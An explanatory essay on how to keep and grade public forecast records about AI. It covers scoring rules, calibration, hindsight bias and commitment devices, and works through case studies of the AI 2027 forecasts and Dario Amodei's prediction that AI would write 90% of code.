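# Public forecast records and scorecards in AI safety: telling errors of direction, scale and mechanism apart

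## What a forecast record is, and three ways a forecast can be wrong

A forecast record is a dated, public list of forecasts that its keeper does not change, so that anyone can grade them once the outcomes are known. A scorecard is a published set of those grades, with the reasons for them. Weather forecasters were publishing such grades by the 1880s, and economists have long scored their own predictions. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, came to the practice more recently. Much of what they recommend depends on claims about how soon AI systems will do certain kinds of work, how much money they will earn and what dangers they will bring. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that registering its 2025 forecasts in advance and comparing them with events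 was useful, and it invites the public to do the same for 2026.

A usable record needs forecasts, their dates, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for which observation will settle each forecast and who decides. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on past events, gives every question such a rule and names the source that determines the answer. Without a rule, forecasters and their critics can slip into ex post reinterpretation, changing the meaning of a forecast once the outcome is known. Many forecasts also rest on conditioning assumptions, inputs that the forecaster takes as given, such as energy prices or the absence of a deliberate AI slowdown. If these are written down, a grader can tell a poor forecast from a sound one whose assumptions turned out to be false.

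### What people record

Forecasters use many methods to make predictions about AI. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, mentions expert probability distributions, extrapolations from benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), trends in computing power and models checked against past data. The method matters less to a grader than the form of the entry, and there are four common forms.

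The simplest forecast is a probability for an event. In a survey the website AI Digest ran for 2025, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. A point forecast is a single number for a quantity. The median respondent in the same survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

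A full distribution spreads probability over every possible value, such as each year a milestone might arrive. The dates newspapers quote for human-level AI are usually one point on such a distribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. It also cites Bio Anchors, a 2020 model based on computing power, which had a median around 2050 but put a good deal of probability on the two decades before.

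A scenario describes a chain of events with causes, dates and often numbers. One example is AI 2027, a 2025 account of AI systems taking over AI research, which the AI Futures Project later graded against events. Scenarios carry the most information about causes, but they are the hardest forecasts to score because the grader must first break the story into separate claims. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts of human-level AI in general to build scenarios and contingency plans, rather than as point estimates to optimise around. An improbable scenario can still help with this planning, so it can be worth writing even if it gets a low grade for accuracy.

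To grade a point forecast, the grader needs to know whether the number is a mean, a median or some other quantity. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated three people predicting a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician knows how the price behaves and gives its true average each day, an optimist always answers 5, and a pessimist always answers 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, with 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist beats the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist wins if the grader divides each miss by the forecast. The statistician was asked for "a forecast" and gave a mean, while absolute error rewards a median, and the two are far apart for a lopsided quantity. Gneiting concludes that the forecaster must either know the error measure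 beforehand or be told which quantity to report, such as the mean. AI revenues and arrival dates are plausibly lopsided too, so an entry reading "$16 billion" should specify which quantity it is.

### Two scores for probabilities

The usual measure for forecasts of events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The grader averages the scores over all forecasts, and lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added together the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions runs from 0 to 1 and gives exactly half that score.

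The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same 70% forecast, it is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. (Some platforms drop the minus sign, so higher scores are better.) The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for extremely confident forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide for a large public forecasting site, shows that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. The same move worsens a wrong forecast's Brier score by less than 0.02.

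Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best result by reporting an honest belief. Metaculus gives an example of a rule that is not proper, in which your score is the probability you gave to the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, but someone who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The choice between proper scores still matters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A record about rare catastrophes, where forecasters often disagree over whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%, will look different under the two scores.

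The continuous ranked probability score is used for forecasts that give a full distribution. Such a forecast implies a probability that the outcome will fall below any given threshold, and the score is the sum of the Brier scores for those probabilities across all possible thresholds.

### Calibration and baselines

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained about half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more. The forecaster was overconfident and could correct this by adjusting the scale.

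A good score depends on more than calibration. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, splits the average Brier score into reliability (the penalty for poor calibration), minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones), plus uncertainty (how hard the questions were). In his example of 64 forecasts, the sum is 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249, or about 0.199 before rounding. A forecaster who knew only that 30 of the 64 events would happen, and said 47% every time, would have almost perfect calibration, no resolution, and a worse score of 0.249. Conversely, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that someone who separates the cases well can score well while being overconfident, and that anyone who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability itself to be right.

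A score means little alone, so graders measure skill against a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In a classic example from 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, and that within two months a critic, G. K. Gilbert, replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley did have some skill, but the percentage of correct forecasts was the wrong measure of it. He had forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, and the constant forecast would have caught none.

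How good a forecaster looks can depend on the baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored three older language models on 568 settled questions. Their Brier scores, between 0.161 and 0.183, were better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but much worse than the 0.084 of the human forecasters on Metaculus. For AI quantities that grow every year, "no change" is a very weak baseline, and a forecaster who beats it may have done no more than notice the trend.

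Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether four of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise. OpenAI dropped one category, and the other three questions resolved as yes. The median forecasts for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%. But three related questions are far too few to judge skill, and scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Defending its community's score of 0.207 on 64 AI questions, Metaculus noted that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than that on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%.

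### Direction, scale and mechanism

These scores measure how far a forecast was from the outcome, but not why it was wrong. To find out why, a grader can sort errors by type.

A direction error occurs when a quantity moves the opposite way from the forecast or falls on the other side of a stated baseline. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

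In a scale error, the forecaster got the direction right but the size of the change wrong. The same error can be described as a timing error, meaning that the predicted level arrived earlier or later than the forecaster said. The same editors predicted in 2023 that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked themselves wrong a year later, and the prediction came true after that. State of AI Report's *Predictions* defends strict deadlines on the ground that a forecast has to be able to fail by missing its date. A pace multiplier expresses a timing error as one number, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecaster expected, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as expected.

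A forecast has a mechanism error when the outcome had different causes from those the forecaster gave, whether or not the outcome matched the forecast. The State of AI Report predicted that Apple's research would speed up the spread of AI that runs on personal devices. Apple shipped such features, but its research contributed little to the trend, and the report recorded a miss.

Separating errors of direction, scale and mechanism is a way to organise grades, not a standard scoring rule. It has no formula for combining the three judgements, and it doesn't guarantee that forecasters will score best by reporting what they believe. Grading direction and scale requires only the forecast, the outcome and a baseline, but grading mechanism requires evidence about causes, on which competent graders may disagree. The most similar practice is probably that of economic forecasters who trace their errors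 to sources, as the Bank of England does when it evaluates its own forecasts.

In an invented example, a firm has revenue of 10, and a forecaster writes that it will reach 20 in a year because consumers will buy subscriptions. It reaches 40, and most of the growth comes from coding tools that the firm sells to businesses. The forecast is right on direction, off by a factor of two on scale, and wrong on mechanism.

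The factor of two depends on the choice to compare levels of revenue. Comparing increases instead makes the miss threefold, because revenue rose by 30 where the forecaster expected 10. A grader could also measure the error in time. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate, it passed 20 after six months, half a year early. It also doubled twice where the forecaster expected one doubling, so the pace multiplier is 2.

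Some scorecards allow only "hit" or "miss". On such a scorecard, the forecaster gets a hit if the question was whether revenue would reach at least 20, but a miss if it was whether revenue would land between 15 and 25, even though the belief and the outcome are the same. Neither grade shows that the firm outgrew the forecast, or records anything about coding tools.

### Why the kind of error matters

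A forecaster can fix a scale error by changing a parameter, but a mechanism error requires a new model. Suppose that in the invented case subscriptions grew only from 10 to 12, and coding tools brought in the other 28. The forecaster's model, in which revenue depends on subscribers, needs a term for coding tools. Raising the subscriber growth rate instead could match the total, which was twice the forecast, but it would worsen the subscription forecast, which was already too high at 20 against 12. A regulator who had used the forecast to prepare for a boom in consumer subscriptions would also be watching the wrong customers, even if the forecaster later corrected the total.

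Some scale errors don't call for a repair. If the forecaster had published a full distribution with a 10% chance of revenue at 40 or above, one result in that range would not be very surprising, and changing the parameter in response may only fit noise. A grader who has only a point forecast can't tell an unlikely result from a wrong parameter.

A forecast can also be right by luck. Suppose the firm ends the year at exactly 20, with subscriptions down to 8 and coding tools at 12. Every numerical score is perfect, even though the forecaster's account of the business is wrong. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that a correct call of an extreme event may even be evidence of poor judgement. They derive this result from a formal model and find it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with data on professional forecasts. NYU Stern's *The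 Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such calls. They predict extreme events often, so they will sometimes be right.

Grading mechanisms also gives forecasters new excuses. Those who missed the number can say afterwards that their reasoning was sound, and any forecaster can claim in hindsight to have had coding tools in mind. Graders can guard against this by grading only the causes that the forecaster recorded beforehand. If the record contains only a number, a grader can judge direction and scale but should leave the mechanism ungraded.

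## How forecasts get reinterpreted after the event, and how a dated record prevents it

Forecasters who claim to have had the right cause in mind all along may be sincere. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe they saw it coming. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the classic experiments on it date from 1975.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, gave students 150-word accounts of obscure events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read the account alone and estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence stating how the event had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Students who read no ending gave a British victory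 a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated it 4.28 when they knew no ending, 5.78 when they had read of a British victory and 4.11 when they had read of a Gurkha victory. This makes it harder to grade mechanisms accurately from memory, because the causes that turned out to matter will seem to have stood out at the time.

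Asking people to set their knowledge aside hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher than students who had never seen an ending. A third experiment asked students to guess what uninformed students had said, and the gap was 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study closer to public forecasting. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

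The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, two of which failed. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021. But there is also evidence from political experts, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for about two decades. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that they remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and other people's as less accurate.

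### Four excuses, and when they are fair

*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) drew on 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts. Many of the experts whose forecasts failed explained the failure in a way that left their theory intact. LeCompte lists seven such defences, four of which come up often in arguments about AI: only the timing was off, the event almost happened, an outside shock intervened, and it was the right mistake to make. Any of these can be true, but a grader can accept one after the event only if the forecaster wrote down beforehand the condition that makes it true.

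A forecaster can fairly say "only the timing was off" if they published a spread of dates, with perhaps 30% of the probability after 2035, or named a date after which they would concede. If they did neither, they can say it however long the event takes to happen, and the forecast can never be shown to be wrong.

A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance does not need to argue that it almost happened, because the forecast already allowed for a miss and the Brier score takes that into account. The argument is reasonable if the record set a margin within which a number would count as close, but it does not work for someone who was certain. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts who used this defence almost never extended it to others. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, which helped the experts he calls "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to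 everything, catch up with the more flexible "foxes". According to LeCompte, however, only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

An outside shock excuses a forecast that was explicitly conditional on that shock not happening. If the entry reads "provided that no war interrupts chip exports" and a war does, the grader should void the forecast and count it as neither a hit nor a miss. The condition has to be specific, because "barring unforeseen events" would excuse anything. Forecasters should also say how likely the condition is to hold. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance if there is peace, and gives peace a 50% chance, is forecasting a 45% chance that peace holds and the event happens.

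The "right mistake" defence holds that the opposite error would have done more harm. A person who sees a 10% risk of disaster may sensibly urge preparation, and the advice can still have been good if nothing happens. But the recorded forecast must then have been 10%. Someone who called the disaster likely and later pleads caution is defending their advice rather than the probability they gave. The AI 2027 scenario made a version of the "right mistake" argument in advance. Its first page compared the project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody can predict a war precisely.

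These defences keep experts from revising their beliefs enough after a failed forecast. Tetlock measured this by comparing how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives some event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, confidence in the first theory should fall to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 57%. Tetlock's hedgehogs moved 19% of the required distance after a failed forecast, which in this example would leave them at about 76%. His foxes moved 59% of it, which would leave them at about 67%. The hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance after successful forecasts, so they were able to learn from events that supported their views.

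### What to write down

The table fills in a record for the firm from the earlier invented example, with revenue of 10 and a forecast of 20.

| Field | Sample entry | Excuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The firm's audited revenue for 2027 will be at least 20 | "I meant signed contracts" |
| Date | 4 January 2027 | "I said so years ago" |
| Horizon | The year ending 31 December 2027 | "It will still happen" |
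| Probability | 60% | "I always thought it was a long shot" |
| Stated reasons | Consumer subscriptions will supply at least 8 of the 10 in new revenue | "I had coding tools in mind" |
| Conditioning assumptions | The firm does not merge with another; if it does, the forecast is void | "Nobody could have foreseen the price war" |
| What would count as failure | Below 20 is a miss; below 15, the forecaster drops the subscriber model | "It was close enough" |
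| Revisions | 1 June 2027: down to 45% after weak spring sales; the 60% stays visible | "I had changed my mind by then" |

Even people who admire a forecast can get its date wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, as a document from two years before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, about fifteen months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This small error makes the forecast look better than it was.

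The failure field in the table has two thresholds. The first determines whether the forecast failed. The forecaster also commits to giving up the model behind the forecast if the second is met, which Tetlock's hedgehogs tended to avoid doing.

Forecasters ought to revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, and this is a problem only when the new version replaces the old one. When AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace of progress in July 2026, it left the old figure on the page and put the new one below it. The State of AI Report does not edit its predictions at all. A revision log should also mark any change in the event being forecast. The model that accompanied AI 2027 forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), also from AI Futures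 Project, says that the group's later model forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. The two milestones might arrive at different times, so a reader can't measure the revision simply by subtracting one date from the other.

### Archives, hashes and bets

A forecaster who controls the web page can alter any of these fields, so outside evidence helps. The simplest is a dated copy held by a third party such as the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If readers trust the archive, the copy shows that the text was online on that date. It can't show that the forecaster published nothing contradictory elsewhere.

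Some forecasts should not be published immediately, for example because they describe a dangerous capability. A forecaster can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which is made with a hash function. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that produces the same string. The forecaster adds a long random number to the forecast and publishes the hash of the two together. Later the forecaster reveals the text and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. Without the random number, a reader could discover the forecast by hashing guesses such as "human-level AI by 2028", then "by 2029", and so on until one matched.

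A match proves that the forecaster had exactly this text when the hash appeared. Confirming that date still requires an outside record, such as an archive or a newspaper. The bigger weakness is that a forecaster could publish hashes of ten forecasts, each naming a different year, and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, forecasters can announce how many forecasts they have sealed and when they will open them all, and graders can count any that stay sealed as misses. Hashing also doesn't make vague wording any clearer.

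A public bet tests the wording of a forecast better than the forecaster's own care does, because an opponent with money at stake has read and accepted the terms. The odds are also evidence of the forecaster's confidence. Someone who risks $200 to win $100 breaks even at a probability of two thirds, so accepting the bet suggests they think the forecast is at least that likely to be right, though people sometimes make small bets for publicity. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so the sceptic can pay first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date.

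### Which curve was the AI 2027 forecast?

Even when a forecast is public and dated, graders may have to decide exactly what to grade. AI 2027 included a graph of "time horizons", the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The curve in AI 2027 rose faster still, and each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the one before. If the first took four months, the next two would take about 3.4 and 2.9, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 4 / 0.15 months, a little over two years.

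The code for the published curve instead applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Doubling a logarithm squares the number, so the successive steps are 4, 16 and 256 instead of 4, 8 and 16. The resulting curve showed faster predicted growth in 2025 than the AI 2027 timelines model did, but reached a similar level at the start of 2027.

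A pseudonymous critic called titotal had raised a second problem in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The curve looked like output from the timelines model but was a simplified sketch. Eli Lifland, who was responsible for the model, had intended to plot a real trajectory but ran out of time.

When the group graded 2025, it therefore reported two pace multipliers for time horizons. The multiplier was 0.66 (well behind schedule) against the displayed curve and 1.04 (slightly ahead) against a central trajectory from the April 2025 model. That trajectory is a typical run among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario.

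The argument for judging the forecast by the displayed curve is that readers saw it and the authors relied on it. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's newest models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo also said the new data were consistent with the prediction, but that it was far too early to call. Authors who get credit when the data fit their curve should also lose credit when the data stop fitting.

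The case for using the central trajectory is that the model was public in April 2025, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit later results. But someone had to pick one trajectory out of many, and the group described its rule for doing so only after titotal's critique, when much of the year's data was in. The rule takes the run closest to all the others, which seems reasonable, but a different reasonable rule could have given a different grade. The curve the authors had intended is a better-documented alternative, because the text beside the graph stated the 15% rule and anyone could have recomputed the curve. In 2025 it ran between the other two, so progress measured against it presumably falls between 0.66 and 1.04.

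The model also had errors. Correcting those found by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, along with a few minor ones, moved its median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's settings. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A grader who replaces the faulty curve with the model would have to explain why the model's errors should be left uncorrected, and it is hard to see where such corrections should end.

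A scorecard should therefore treat the displayed curve as the forecast and grade it 0.66. The 1.04 is useful evidence about the model and should appear beside that grade, with a note on when the group chose the trajectory. AI Futures Project points out that the faulty graph made its case look weaker than it was in 2025, because the new AI systems would have looked further ahead of schedule against the model's central trajectory. That is correct, but it doesn't change which curve the group gave the public.

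Even the choice of starting date leaves room for reinterpretation. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had a time horizon of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system from which the forecast began. Counting from Sonnet's release on 24 February, the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Counting from the forecasting model's publication on 1 April, the group got a doubling time of about four months, but it used an interval of 3.2 months. The correct interval is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of just over five months.

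### A scenario's date and its authors' median

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder appears in March 2027, and many readers took that for the date its authors expected. At publication Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave even odds of its arrival, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. Their mode, the single most likely year, was 2027. The mode and median can differ widely when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 50% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year, and the median is the end of 2029.

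The confusion reached the newspapers when the group published a new model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists errors in the Guardian, the Independent and other outlets. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old modal year with a different statistic from the new model, and credited Kokotajlo with a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. The group concedes that it did not display its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. So the newspapers were right that both men now expected human-level AI later, although they had the starting point wrong.

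Dated evidence counts against the reasonable suspicion that the AI 2027 forecast was reinterpreted after the event. Kokotajlo said publicly in February 2025, before the scenario appeared, that his median had moved to 2028, and the original write-up stated that Lifland's median was later than the models'. The website was less clear. A note explaining that 2027 was the modal year was added only on 22 November 2025, and is marked with that date. Elsewhere on the site, AI Futures Project describes a role-playing exercise that starts in April 2027, just after a company has built a superhuman coder, because this is the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". A reader could reasonably have taken that to mean more confidence than a median of 2028 or 2030 implies.

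The clarification also includes a log of both men's medians going back to 2018, which is more useful than memory but weaker than a record kept at the time. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a reconstruction from a 30% forecast for 2040. His November 2020 entry concerns a "point of no return" and his November 2023 entry concerns the automation of remote jobs, so the log combines forecasts of different events. Lifland's median fell from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, one of the largest moves in the log. He knows the 2038 figure because he entered it in a survey, but he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind.

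## Resolution criteria, and claims too vague to grade

Graders may disagree about whether a forecast came true even if the forecaster dated it, archived it and logged every revision. To prevent this, the forecast needs a resolution criterion that specifies the quantity, the source that will report it, the threshold, the date, the judge, and what happens if the source disappears or changes.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, covers a bet between AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Under the ledger's rule, an AI built before the contest had to reach the gold-medal cutoff under competition conditions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, exactly the cutoff, and the ledger records a hit. The question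 was easy to write because the olympiad sets new problems and announces a cutoff every year for its own purposes, but few questions about AI can rely on an institution like that.

Forecasters tend to forget the last item, the plan for a lost source. OpenAI dropped one of the four risk categories in the AI Digest survey, so the question about that category could not be resolved. The usual remedy is to void the forecast, but a company may stop publishing a figure because it has become embarrassing, and voiding would then remove misses from the record more often than hits. If the forecaster controls the source, it is safer to count an unpublished figure as a miss.

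A precise criterion can also fail to capture what the forecaster meant. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The ledger counts this as met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and as failed if their numbers kept growing. The United States had 30,723 radiologists in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, so the ledger records a miss. The headcount is a fair test of Hinton's advice but a poor test of his claim that AI would read scans better, because hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even after that happened, if the law required a doctor or demand for scans grew.

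A looser rule, such as "AI reads scans better than radiologists", keeps his meaning, but both sides could claim to have won. Critics object to precise rules too, because they reward people who study the wording more closely than the events being forecast. Astral Codex Ten complains that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". A forecaster can reduce both problems by recording the precise rule along with a sentence on what it is meant to measure, so that a grader can at least report when the rule fails to measure that.

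### Did AI write 90% of the code?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and he expected to reach it "in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

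This prediction has a threshold and a deadline of 10 September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant, how to count it, who would report the figure or who would judge the result, and he gave no probability. Elsewhere in the talk he mentioned 70 or 80 percent confidence, but for the much larger claim that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

The plainest reading is all code, which nobody measures. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains that the published percentages cover different people and different kinds of code, so averaging them would not give a share for the industry. They do all fall well short of 90%, however:

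- Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written code in open-source projects. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions from US contributors by December 2024, three months before the forecast.
- DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written. (Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase.) The average was 22% in the last quarter of 2025 and 27.4% in the next.
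- JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed over 15,000 developers between May and July 2026. On average they said that AI agents had written 47% of their code outright, that they had written 38% with some AI help, and that they had written 27% alone. The figures add up to 112% because respondents chose from ranges. After rescaling, even counting all the AI-assisted code as AI-written gives only about 76%.

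Google, which builds its own AI systems, also fell short. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) took what he called the charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. His stated rule counted code from the kind of work that employees do or might otherwise have done, measured mainly by what they merge, and excluded code that AI systems produce during their own training. By that rule, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code in October 2025, and around 90% on a minority of teams. If the count included all useful code, even scripts run once and discarded, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

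Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the leadership's estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be an underestimate, because other automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines. If those tools produced a tenth of all lines, Claude's 80% would be 89% of the rest.

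In October 2026, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. If a contribution means a merged line, the forecast on this reading came true within about eighteen months instead of six.

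The filing and the earlier measurement may not count the same thing. Anthropic earlier reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the amended filing that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. Output may have risen that fast, but a wider definition of what counts as a contribution would also explain the jump. So would a few extremely prolific engineers, who raise the average more than they raise the figure for a typical engineer.

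The multiple also shows that the 90% share is a poor measure of human work. If an engineer's output is 45 times what it was in 2024 and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is still 4.5 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. AI can reach a 90% share by adding code that nobody would otherwise have written, without replacing any that people write.

| Reading of "the code" | Grade at the September 2025 deadline | Position by autumn 2026 |
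|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Clear miss | Still well short |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Miss | Reached, if the filing's "contributions" are merged lines |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including discarded scripts | Too close to settle | Reached |
| Code on some Anthropic teams | Probable hit | Reached |

AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed, which is the right grade for the words Amodei used. He named no company, and "the code" most naturally means code in general. A grader who prefers to count merged lines at Anthropic should also record a miss, and can add that the error was one of timing. Only the weakest reading gives a probable hit, but that reading makes the forecast nearly empty, because a few enthusiastic teams can reach almost any share. The ledger had settled only five forecasts by August 2026 and counted one as a hit, so reversing this grade would double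 the hit rate from 20% to 40%.

Amodei himself has interpreted the forecast in different ways. Greenblatt quotes him in September 2025 saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked if he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams, though "not uniformly". In early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said the forecast was about "lines of code" and had come true "at least at some places".

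He also complained to Patel that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer engineers. The transcript supports him, since he had said in the same answer that programmers would still have work to do. He now calls 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and lists stronger ones, such as AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up systems. Those criteria would be more informative about jobs, but someone would have to define a task before anyone could count tasks.

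The twelve-month forecast is even harder to grade, because no outcome contradicts the claim that something "may" happen. The evidence also conflicts. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to the news site Observer. Four months later, by Anthropic's count of merged lines, the share was just over 80%.

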